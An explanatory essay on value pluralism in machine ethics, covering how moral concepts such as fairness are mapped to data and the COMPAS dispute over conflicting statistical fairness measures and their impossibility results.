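# Value pluralism in machine ethics: can different mappings of one moral concept to data all be acceptable?

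## What does it mean to map a moral concept to data?

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. To treat people fairly or avoid harming them, a machine needs a procedure that takes recorded facts about a case and produces a verdict. Moral words do not specify this procedure, so someone has to supply it. Two careful people can supply different procedures for the same word and reach opposite verdicts on the same case. Value pluralism in machine ethics concerns whether both procedures can be acceptable.

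412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from grocers and canteens, and its volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Someone has to choose the recipient of each load. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe a year in which the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients each built a computer model of how to choose. The researchers had drawn eight factors from an earlier study of what these groups considered a fair allocation, and everyone worked from the same list: travel time, number of clients, access to fresh food in the neighbourhood, median income, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations over the past three months, and type of food. The staff tended to weight travel time and time since the last donation far above the rest. One volunteer, V6 in the study, cared most about food access, income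 and poverty.

Suppose one pantry is ten minutes away, last had a delivery eleven weeks ago and serves a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 12 percent. Another is forty minutes away, last had a delivery two weeks ago and serves a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 50 percent. The food would go to the nearer pantry under weights like the staff's, and to the farther one under weights like V6's.

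Fairness is the moral concept here, an idea that people use to judge persons, acts or arrangements. The eight factors are features, meaning recorded properties of a case that a computer can use. Each participant's model is a mapping, a rule that takes a case's features and returns whether, or how far, the moral concept applies. A mapping usually reflects a conception, which is one worked-out understanding of the concept. V6's weights fit a conception of fairness as giving to those in greatest need, while a heavy weight on the last donation would fit a conception of fairness as taking turns. The charity's data don't include need itself, so the neighbourhood's recorded poverty rate serves as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for what one cares about.

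### Written by hand or learned from examples

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 systems designed mainly to behave ethically, which researchers had either built or described in enough detail to build. The researchers' usual motive was that machines are taking over more decisions with less human control, so people need to be able to rely on how the machines act. Some researchers hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral decision, and that it gives up benefits such as fewer traffic accidents. If they are right, someone still has to write a mapping for a moral word even when people disagree about it.

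Some designers write the mapping by hand. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a planning program evaluates courses of action against several "moral considerations", each of which includes a function that assigns moral worth to states of the world. For act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, that worth is a real number representing the utility an action gains or loses. The designer still has to specify where the number comes from. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) found the same approach in several older hand-built systems, whose designers replaced an abstract idea such as well-being with concrete "ethical features" and then ranked or balanced them. One of these systems prioritized harm to humans over harm to robots, and then considered how severe the harm was.

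Other designers let a program learn the mapping from human judgments. The food charity's participants first chose between two randomly generated recipients 40 to 50 times, and a program found the weights that best reproduced their choices. Later, most of them also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Of the 15 who compared their two models, ten preferred the learned one and five preferred the one they had written.

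The method affected the result. The pairs made F3, a staff member who makes these decisions for a living, think of day-to-day operations, and her learned model gave a lot of weight to travel time. Her handwritten rule favoured recipients in poor areas. She kept the learned model because she thought travel time and the last donation matter most in practice. R2, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his handwritten model because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though it agreed with only 76 percent of his answers to new questions, while his learned model agreed with 90 percent. So one person can produce two mappings of what is nominally a single view, and the one that better predicts that person's choices may not be the one he or she endorses.

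### Four levels between a word and a number

Social scientists have long faced this problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly either. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) borrow a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Its three steps connect four levels: background concept, systematised concept, measurement instrument and individual measurements.

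Recidivism, or falling back into crime, shows how the scheme works. The background concept is all the meanings people attach to the word, such as any new offence, only a violent one, or perhaps a return to an old way of life. Systematisation means picking one meaning and spelling it out, for example "commits a new misdemeanour or felony within two years". The result is the systematised concept. Operationalisation means choosing observable quantities and formulas to stand for a concept that nobody can observe directly. Nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit, but the police record arrests, so the instrument might be a rule that counts a person as a recidivist if the records show an arrest within the two years. Application means running that rule on actual files to get the individual measurements, which are one for each person the rule counts as a recidivist and zero for everyone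 else.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) examines a real instrument of this kind, COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed for the US justice system. COMPAS scores defendants from one to ten for their risk of recidivism, which its documentation defines as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition treats arrest, a proxy for reoffending, as recidivism itself. Anyone who accepts it can no longer ask how well arrests track crimes, although some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest.

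Even a modest concept can be operationalised in many ways. Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to others, and income is the simplest proxy for it. Jacobs and Wallach point out that someone who chooses income must still choose a formula. One can set status equal to income, assume that income grows with the square of status, or treat income as status plus random noise. Income must also be measured. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window, so someone paid a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Social scientists test for such failures by assessing construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures its intended concept.

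In the vocabulary of machine ethics, a moral concept is a background concept, a conception is a systematised concept, and a mapping is an instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of "demeaning text", which can mean many things. A definition narrows it to output that dehumanises or offends, or that threatens people's security or dignity. This is still loose, so the next step is to list linguistic patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease. A classifier trained to detect these patterns is the instrument, and its yes-or-no labels on individual texts are the measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the middle steps. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotyping in language models, went straight from a broad definition to paid online workers, who had to rely on their own, possibly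 contradictory, ideas of what a stereotype is.

Whether somebody reoffended is a fact, even if nobody knows it. Moral concepts may not have such facts behind them, and this difference matters a great deal for pluralism. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the comparison with pictures of animals, where the correct label depends on whether the photograph shows a giraffe. Whether objective moral values exist is controversial, and those who believe in them concede that finding out what is permissible is harder than identifying a giraffe. A designer who wants to check a mapping of fairness therefore has no set of correct answers that everybody accepts.

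### A moral judgment as a table and a weighted sum

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives a very literal example of mapping a moral concept to data. It describes a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that expresses moral dilemmas as arithmetic. The dilemmas came from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. By October 2017, the site had gathered over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

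The model first describes each outcome as a list of 24 counts, Θ, recording who survives and under what circumstances: two old men, for example, or three pedestrians who were crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones, A, with 18 rows and 24 columns, then translates the counts into abstract features. The column for "old man" has a one in the row for "old" and another in the row for "male", so two old men add two to each. Every respondent has a list of weights, w, one per feature. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum

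u(Θ) = w · AΘ

and the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve depends on the difference U between the value of swerving and the value of staying:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Suppose that swerving saves a female doctor and staying on course saves an ordinary man. One imaginary respondent has a weight of 0.6 on "doctor", 0.2 on "female" and zero on everything else, so U is 0.8 and the model predicts a 69 percent chance of swerving. For a second respondent, with 0 on "doctor" and −0.2 on "female", the predicted chance is 45 percent, which slightly favors staying on course. The predictions differ only because the respondents have different weights, since the facts and the table are the same for both.

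Since each visitor answered only 13 dilemmas per session, Kim and colleagues treated a person's weights as a variation on the average of a group, such as a country, and inferred both together. From 1,287 answers by 99 Danes, they estimated a Danish norm and found individuals who departed from it in different directions. In a separate test, they fitted the model on eight of a person's answers and used it to predict the other five. The model predicted these better than a version with one set of weights for everybody, which is some evidence that people's differences were more than noise.

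The researchers chose which features had rows in the table, so the respondents could give weight only to those features. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) illustrates the problem with race. If a culture values the lives of a minority less, a model with a row for race would reproduce that prejudice. Leaving the row out is an ethical choice by the modeller, and the model then no longer describes the culture accurately. The paper also argues that the fitted "utility" measures only what people prefer, whereas utilitarians use the word to mean something valuable in itself.

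Adding up weighted factors is also a choice. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people in the United States which of two patients should get a donated kidney, and why. On one hard pair, two participants chose different patients because one decided by the years of life the patient would gain and the other by time on the waiting list. A weighted sum can represent this disagreement with different weights. It does badly at representing the participant who cared whether a patient had any dependent children but not whether there were one or two, or those who thought dependents mattered only if they were young. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar transformations. Changing the weights in a plain sum of the raw figures will not reproduce their reasoning, because their rules took a different form.

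### Disputes about measuring and disputes about meaning

Jacobs and Wallach draw a distinction that helps sort such disagreements into those about how to measure one conception and those about which conception to hold.

Suppose V6 and a fellow volunteer agree that fair allocation follows need, but one measures need by the poverty rate and the other by access to fresh food. They could ask a few hundred pantry clients how often they skip meals and see which measure tracks the answers more closely. Now suppose the fellow volunteer thinks instead that a fair system serves whoever has waited longest. The survey can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what fairness requires. Jacobs and Wallach call this a debate about values. They argue that computer scientists have treated most of their debates about fairness as debates about formulas, which hides the choice of values from the people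 it affects most. Wallach and colleagues propose writing the conception down in ordinary language before building the instrument, so that policymakers, users and members of marginalised groups can object to it. Non-programmers can have a view on whether hate speech means speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing, but few could find that choice in a classifier's code.

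The two kinds of dispute can overlap. For example, one conception of fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Measuring it requires deciding which people are similar, and Jacobs and Wallach note that similarity is itself contested, so this seemingly technical task also involves a dispute about values.

The mappings alone also cannot tell us what kind of dispute people are having. Most of the people interviewed about kidney allocation thought time on the waiting list was important, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of years spent suffering on dialysis, and some thought that those who had waited longest had the fairest claim. Two interviewees could therefore give waiting time the same weight but hold different conceptions. Their judgments would differ only when the patient who had waited longest was not the one in most urgent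 need.

### Many values, or many renderings of one value

In moral philosophy, value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. Monists think that all value reduces to a single thing, such as well-being. Pluralism about mappings is a different claim, that more than one mapping of the same moral concept to data can be acceptable.

Value pluralism and the claim that one concept can have several acceptable mappings do not imply each other. A monist who thinks well-being is the only value still has to compute it, and Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that different measures of utility can lead to different decisions, so the monist may face several defensible mappings of that one value. A value pluralist may believe that fairness and liberty are separate values and that each has exactly one right mapping. The two claims can be connected, though, because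 one name may cover several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) makes this point about "well-being", which may be shorthand for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and more. If "fairness" is also shorthand, two rival mappings of it may each capture a different value.

The two questions are easy to confuse in the food charity case. Lee and colleagues count travel time as efficiency and reserve "equity" for giving to recipients in greater need. The staff and V6 therefore disagree partly about how much fairness should give way to shorter drives. Only the rest of their disagreement, over whether to favour those who have waited or those who are poor, is about what fairness is.

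The encyclopedia also stresses that value pluralism does not entail relativism, the idea that all systems of values are equally true. Pluralism about mappings does not entail it either. Someone can accept both need and waiting time as ways to map fairness to data and still reject a rule that sends the food to the dispatcher's friends.

### Three senses of "acceptable"

The plausibility of pluralism about mappings depends on whether "acceptable" means reasonable, correct or legitimate. A mapping is reasonable if a careful person may hold it after considering the facts and thinking it through. It is correct if it is true to the concept, as when a mapping of fairness marks as fair what really is fair. It is legitimate if an institution may impose it on others, including those who would have chosen a different one.

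It is easy to show that several mappings can be reasonable, since the charity's participants spent hours on theirs and still disagreed. It is harder to show that more than one can be correct. If fairness requires that the load go to one of the two invented pantries, then at most one of the two verdicts is right, however careful both people were. Those who think that two conflicting mappings can both be correct need to explain how the concept could allow it.

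Legitimacy depends on how an institution came to adopt a mapping as well as on what the mapping contains. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people under it have good reason to support it, and note that democracies usually seek that support by asking for people's input. By this standard, even the one correct rule of fairness would not be legitimate if an engineer quietly installed it. A rule that everyone helped make could be legitimate and still be mistaken. The charity's final algorithm combined all the participants' models by a vote, and V6 called it fair because everyone had helped make it. She still thought the staff had their priorities wrong, and trusted the organisation less for it.

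## How can two measures of fairness conflict, and is one of them correct?

The food charity's participants disagreed about who should get a load of food. Courts, banks and employers face a related problem when they want to know whether a program they use to predict people's behavior treats different groups fairly. Researchers have proposed about twenty measures for this, each of which is a mapping of fairness to data. Its features are the program's predictions, the outcomes that followed and each person's group, and its output is a verdict on whether the program is fair.

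COMPAS, the tool that scores US defendants from one to ten for their risk of a new arrest, was fair by one such measure and unfair by another. The dispute started a large literature, partly because researchers found that hardly any tool could satisfy both measures.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. It counted any score above four as high-risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

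Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was correct about equally often for both groups. Flores and two colleagues added in a separate rebuttal that people with the same score had about the same rate of new arrests, whatever their race. The two sides had measured different things, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's records on 6,150 black and white defendants and found the patterns that each side had reported.

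Suppose a tool flags some people as likely to reoffend, and suppose for now that the records show everyone who does. A false positive is a person whom the tool flags but who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a reoffender whom it fails to flag. The main measures are then these:

- Demographic parity holds when the tool flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false positive rates hold when, among the people who do not reoffend, the tool flags the same share of each group.
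- Equal predictive value holds when, among the people the tool flags, the same share of each group reoffends.
- Calibration holds when, among the people with any given score, the same share of each group reoffends. A stricter version, calibration within groups, also requires that share to match the score, so that 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend.

ProPublica used false positive and false negative rates, Northpointe used predictive value, and Flores and colleagues used calibration. Demographic parity played little part. Chouldechova thinks it is hard to justify for predicting crime, although it suits hiring and admissions, where the law sometimes requires it.

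False positive rates and predictive value both depend on how many people the tool wrongly flags as high-risk, but they compare that number with different totals. The false positive rate divides it by the number of people who do not reoffend. This rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being labeled high-risk anyway. Predictive value covers only the people labeled high-risk, so it matters to a judge who has one of them in court and wants to know how reliable the label is.

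The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which measure is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that two people may be alike because they will behave the same way, in which case they should get the same label, or because they have the same label, in which case they should be equally likely to reoffend.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

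Chouldechova showed that the two measures are tied together by an equation. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Write PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then, in every group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The tool rightly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that it wrongly flags. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the share of non-reoffenders that it wrongly flags.

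Suppose the base rate of reoffending is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and each group has 1,000 people. In both groups, the tool misses 20 percent of reoffenders and has a predictive value of 80 percent. The last column of the table shows the effect of adjusting the tool to give group B the same false positive rate as group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the adjustment |
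|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% | 32% |

Before the adjustment, the tool meets Northpointe's measure but fails ProPublica's, because people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B. Afterwards the false positive rates match, but only about half of the people labelled in group B reoffend. The tool fails demographic parity before and after the adjustment.

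One could instead keep the predictive value at 80 percent and lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent. The tool could then wrongly flag only 25 people in group A, so it could rightly flag only 100, and it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar result with COMPAS. To give black and white defendants the same false positive rate while keeping the predictive value observed for white defendants, the tool would have had to miss about 70 percent of the black defendants who went on to have a new arrest.

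The base rates in the Broward County records were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the equation would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants with new arrests than of the white defendants with new arrests.

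People can lose their freedom because of these gaps. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives a long sentence to everyone labelled high-risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the difference between the long and short sentences, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If people labelled high-risk got a year in jail and everyone else got none, those who do not reoffend would serve an average of 73 days in group A and 18 days in group B. In at least some cases, she prefers to give up equal predictive value, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

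Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability and not just a label. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, the second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

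A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1. That requires perfect prediction, with a score of 0 for everyone who will not reoffend and 1 for everyone who will. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but those scores are useless for telling people apart.

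The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a judge who estimated each defendant's risk by intuition would face the same limits as COMPAS.

### How much room approximation leaves

The theorem concerns exact equality, which few people who run such tools would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore asked how often the measures could be satisfied together if small gaps were acceptable. In one calculation, they counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that would work for pairs of groups with various base rates. Raising the permitted gap from zero to ten percentage points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314.

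They then turned to five real datasets, on school exams in Ukraine, pupils in Portugal, bank loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and work and travel in New York. Combining the outcomes in these data with groupings such as sex, race or place of residence gave 32 cases. For each case they searched for a set of people to flag whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were nearly equal across groups. They found such a set in 29 cases, for at least some number of people flagged. The search sometimes succeeded even when base rates differed widely between groups. For New Yorkers' travel times, base rates differed by up to 21 points between racial groups, yet the search succeeded when flagging anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of people. It failed for Ukraine's German exam, where the gap between rural and urban pupils was 18 points but the outcome was much rarer.

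Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which is compatible with what Bell and colleagues found. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the situation must come ever closer to perfect prediction or equal base rates. The theorem doesn't specify how far from both the situation can be when the permitted gap is, say, five points, and Bell and colleagues found that it can be far.

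Bell and colleagues' search used the actual outcomes, which no working tool has. It showed that a suitable set of people existed, but a designer would still have to build a model that picks them out before anyone knows what they will do. They leave that problem open.

A permitted gap in percentage points can also hide a large difference in risk. Suppose the tool from the table flagged only the surest cases, so that it caught 20 percent of reoffenders in each group while its predictive value stayed at 80 percent. It would wrongly flag 25 people in group A and ten in group B, for false positive rates of 5 percent and 1.25 percent. The gap of 3.75 points would pass a five-point test, but people in group A who do not reoffend would still be four times as likely to be flagged, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks that ratio was the injustice.

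So some real tools will come close to satisfying every measure, and the theorem does not show that every tool must be badly unfair by at least one. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) see this as a reason to keep several conflicting measures and set a tolerance for each. But much of the original disagreement returns when people have to choose the tolerances and decide whether to state them as differences or ratios.

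### Two beliefs about what nobody can observe

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are accurate. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement over fairness to different beliefs about how records relate to the qualities they are meant to measure.

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision as a path through three "spaces". Take a college that wants to admit applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. The construct space contains each applicant's real grit, along with any other qualities the college would use if it could see them. The observed space contains what the college can record, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance, school grades and scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or rejection. Each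 space has a measure of distance, based on how alike two applicants are. Friedler and colleagues want applicants who are close together in the construct space to end up close together in the decision space. The college can't see the construct space, so it has to make an assumption about it before it can claim to have done this.

One possible assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that applicants' records differ about as much as their real qualities do. If so, the college can be fair by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar records, a measure researchers call individual fairness. Friedler and colleagues prove that even then, a plain yes or no cannot be perfectly fair, because any cut-off will separate two applicants who are almost identical.

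Another assumption is "we're all equal", which means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so any large difference between their records must have arisen in the recording. Researchers have found that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American test takers, which is some evidence of such distortion. Under this assumption, the college avoids discrimination by admitting about the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

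Each measure does what its supporters want if the assumption behind it is true, and can do harm if it isn't. If the groups really differ and the records are accurate, demographic parity will turn away some applicants in favour of less qualified ones from the other group. If the records understate one group's abilities, treating similar records alike will carry that error into the decisions.

The same problem affects the table of invented groups. Suppose the police catch everyone who reoffends in group A, but only two in five of those who do in group B. Then 500 people actually reoffend in each group, and the gap in base rates comes entirely from the policing. Of the 800 members of group B with no recorded reoffence, 300 did reoffend. The false positive rate and the predictive value for that group are both wrong, because both are calculated from these records. Chouldechova raises this worry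 about the Broward County data, where a new arrest stands in for a new crime. She cites FBI figures showing that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure to use, but both treated arrest records as an accurate account of who had reoffended.

Better data could settle some disagreements about which assumption to make, but not all, because "we're all equal" has two readings. The first is that the groups do not differ in the relevant qualities, which is a factual claim that a better test could refute. The second is that they do differ, but only because of things outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, and that the college ought to ignore those differences. Friedler and colleagues note that both readings lead to the same mathematics. No test could refute the second reading,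 because it is a view about what people deserve. Two colleges could agree on every fact about their applicants and still choose different measures, because one wants to reward achievement and the other to even out advantages of birth.

### Coins and rooms

A philosopher who thinks only one measure is correct can accept all of this mathematics. If several requirements cannot all hold at once, perhaps most of them are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues this way about eleven measures. He describes a prediction program that is clearly fair and checks which measures it fails, because fairness cannot require a measure that such a program fails.

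In his example, each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The program has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above one half. It doesn't use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Suppose the coins happen to be distributed between the rooms as follows, and that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

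| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share for whom the program predicts heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The program fails demographic parity, equal error rates, equal predictive value and every other measure on Hedden's list except one. Room B has more coins that are close to even, so its people are harder to predict. The base rates are the same in both rooms, so unequal base rates can't explain the failures. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because a program that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would meet all three of their conditions, though only by ignoring the labels.

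Calibration within groups is the only measure that the example does not rule out. In both rooms, three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads. Hedden also argues for calibration directly. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to one chance of reoffending for men and another for women, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's sex, and he thinks this amounts to treating people differently because of their group. He is more cautious about whether calibration is enough, since fairness might also require a program to ignore race and anything that stands in for race.

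That extra requirement, the rule against using group membership, can conflict with calibration. Hedden imagines that the coins have lost their labels, and that we know only that every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30 percent chance. A program then has to use the room to be calibrated. Hedden would give up the rule, but someone who cared more about it could give up calibration instead, so people might still disagree about even his short list.

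Several critics reply that Hedden's coin example is unlike predictions about people. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes one version of this reply, from Viganò and three colleagues. Hedden's program uses a fact about each person's own coin, whereas a tool such as COMPAS predicts a defendant's behavior from how other people with similar answers have behaved. The critics think that measures like equal false positive rates apply only to predictions of the second kind. Fleisher answers with a modified example in which a factory makes the coins in batches, every coin in a batch is weighted the same way, and the labels are based on how earlier coins in the batch have landed. The program now predicts how each coin will land from the record of other coins, and the result still seems fair.

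Another version of the reply is harder to answer with a new example. Race has shaped where people live, how often the police stop them and what their records look like, whereas being in room A harmed nobody and changed nobody's coin. Hedden admits this and says it doesn't matter, because a single fair program that fails a measure is enough to show that fairness does not always require that measure. He is right about that, but a critic can narrow the claim and say that equal error rates matter for groups with a history of unjust treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view like this from Lazar and Stone, who hold that past injustice can give us reasons, which we wouldn't have in every possible world, to care about a tool's accuracy for different groups. The coin example doesn't refute the narrower claim, because the groups in it have no such history. Hedden's argument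 therefore defeats these measures as universal definitions of fairness, but it doesn't settle whether a court should require COMPAS to meet one of them.

### Is calibration itself required?

Hu (2025) objects to the idea behind calibration, that a score means the same thing for everyone. According to the encyclopedia, Hu argues that a tool can be calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, but that only a perfectly accurate tool can be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Statisticians call this a reference-class problem, because the probability we assign to a person depends on the class we put them in.

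Suppose 100 black and 100 white defendants each have a score of 0.7, and 70 in each group reoffend. The tool is calibrated by race at that score. Suppose also that 50 defendants in each group are under 25, and that 45 of them reoffend, compared with 25 of the 50 older defendants. Among defendants who score 0.7, the young then have a 90 percent chance of reoffending and the rest have a 50 percent chance. An older defendant could fairly complain that the score overstates his risk.

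The natural answer is that only some groups matter. Eva, another philosopher, says that we are likely to care about groups such as those defined by race and sex. That seems sensible, but it makes calibration depend on a list of groups based on our moral and political concerns. Two people who both accept calibration could disagree about whether age, disability or postcode belongs on the list, and so reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

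Fleisher also offers counterexamples to calibration. In one, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Because a missed house may poison a child and treatment is cheap, the city's system gives every house the top score of ten. Black families are more likely to live in houses with lead, so a house scored ten is more likely to have lead if a black family lives there than if a white family does. The system is therefore not calibrated, yet nobody has been wronged. A defender of Hedden could reply that the tens express a decision to treat every house rather than a prediction, and Hedden separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. In another of Fleisher's cases, a college deliberately scores black applicants higher than their chance of graduating would justify, to make up for past injustice. This counts against calibration only for readers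 who already think affirmative action is fair, as Fleisher does.

It is easier to show that calibration is not enough. Eva imagines a bank that judges applicants only by postcode, intending to keep out black borrowers, who live mostly in poorer areas. If black and white people within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank is still discriminating. Training a program to be accurate also often makes it calibrated, so some researchers doubt that calibration reveals much about bias, and a company whose product passes the test has an incentive to favour it.

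### Reconciling the measures by matching

Beigang (2023) tries to reduce the conflict between the measures, rather than choose one, by changing which people are compared. ProPublica compared all black defendants with all white defendants. Beigang would match people from the two groups who are similar in every other relevant respect, then check error rates and predictive values among the matched pairs. For COMPAS, this could mean comparing a black defendant only with a white defendant of the same age, charge and criminal record. Such matching tends to reduce the difference in base rates that caused the conflict.

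The method assumes that race can be separated from the things that go along with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, deny this. They give the example of a program that learns to favour mathematics graduates when predicting who will succeed as a programmer. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in our society, the program is responding to sex even though its data don't include anyone's sex. Similarly, if heavier policing is part of what it is to be black in America, matching defendants by number of past arrests removes part of what the comparison was supposed to detect.

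Fleisher also objects that matching requires a judgment about which people are similar, which was already a problem for individual fairness, and that it rests on idealised assumptions that real data often won't meet. He adds that the modified measures are still open to the usual counterexamples. If these objections are right, matching gives investigators another useful comparison, but they still have to decide what fairness requires, now by choosing which differences between people to hold fixed.

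### Measures as evidence

Fleisher proposes that none of these measures defines fairness. Passing one is some evidence that a system is fair, and failing it is some evidence that it is unfair. The strength of this evidence depends on the setting and on what else people know. On this view, two measures can disagree without contradicting each other, as two medical tests can when one points to an illness and the other doesn't.

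His examples show how much the setting matters. In one, taken from Castro, a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. More men than women reoffend violently, so a calibrated tool will wrongly flag a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. The false positive rates differ much as they did with COMPAS, but few people would call this unfair to men, because those flagged are offered help. The same gap is more worrying when people who are wrongly flagged go to jail.

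On this view, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is a reason for suspicion, but the base rates differed, so even a tool built honestly and carefully would be expected to produce some gap. Chouldechova looked only at defendants with no new arrest and found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she took account of age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. This makes it less likely that differences in criminal record explain the whole gap. It doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, and an investigator would next look at the questions COMPAS asks and at how judges use the answers.

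The evidence view explains why people found several measures plausible and why each has counterexamples. But engineers often instruct a program to minimise its errors while keeping, say, false positive rates equal, assuming the result will be fair. If equal rates are only evidence of fairness, a program can satisfy the instruction and still be unfair. It might even equalise the rates by making worse predictions for one group, which helps nobody.

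Some researchers prefer to say that each measure captures a different kind of fairness, suited to a different setting. Fleisher rejects this, stressing that counterexamples to any measure are easy to build in many settings. But treating the measures as evidence of fairness, rather than as definitions of it, does not settle which conception of fairness is correct, or whether only one is. Someone who thinks fairness is about accurate judgment and someone who thinks it is about not adding to past injustice could look at the same gap in the COMPAS figures and reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

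### The charge of a category error

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the whole debate has been about the wrong object. A category error is the mistake of ascribing a property to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what colour a number is. He thinks a prediction program's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. If "fair" describes what happens to people, it has to describe the whole arrangement of officials, rules, appeals and software, which nobody can judge by looking at the software alone.

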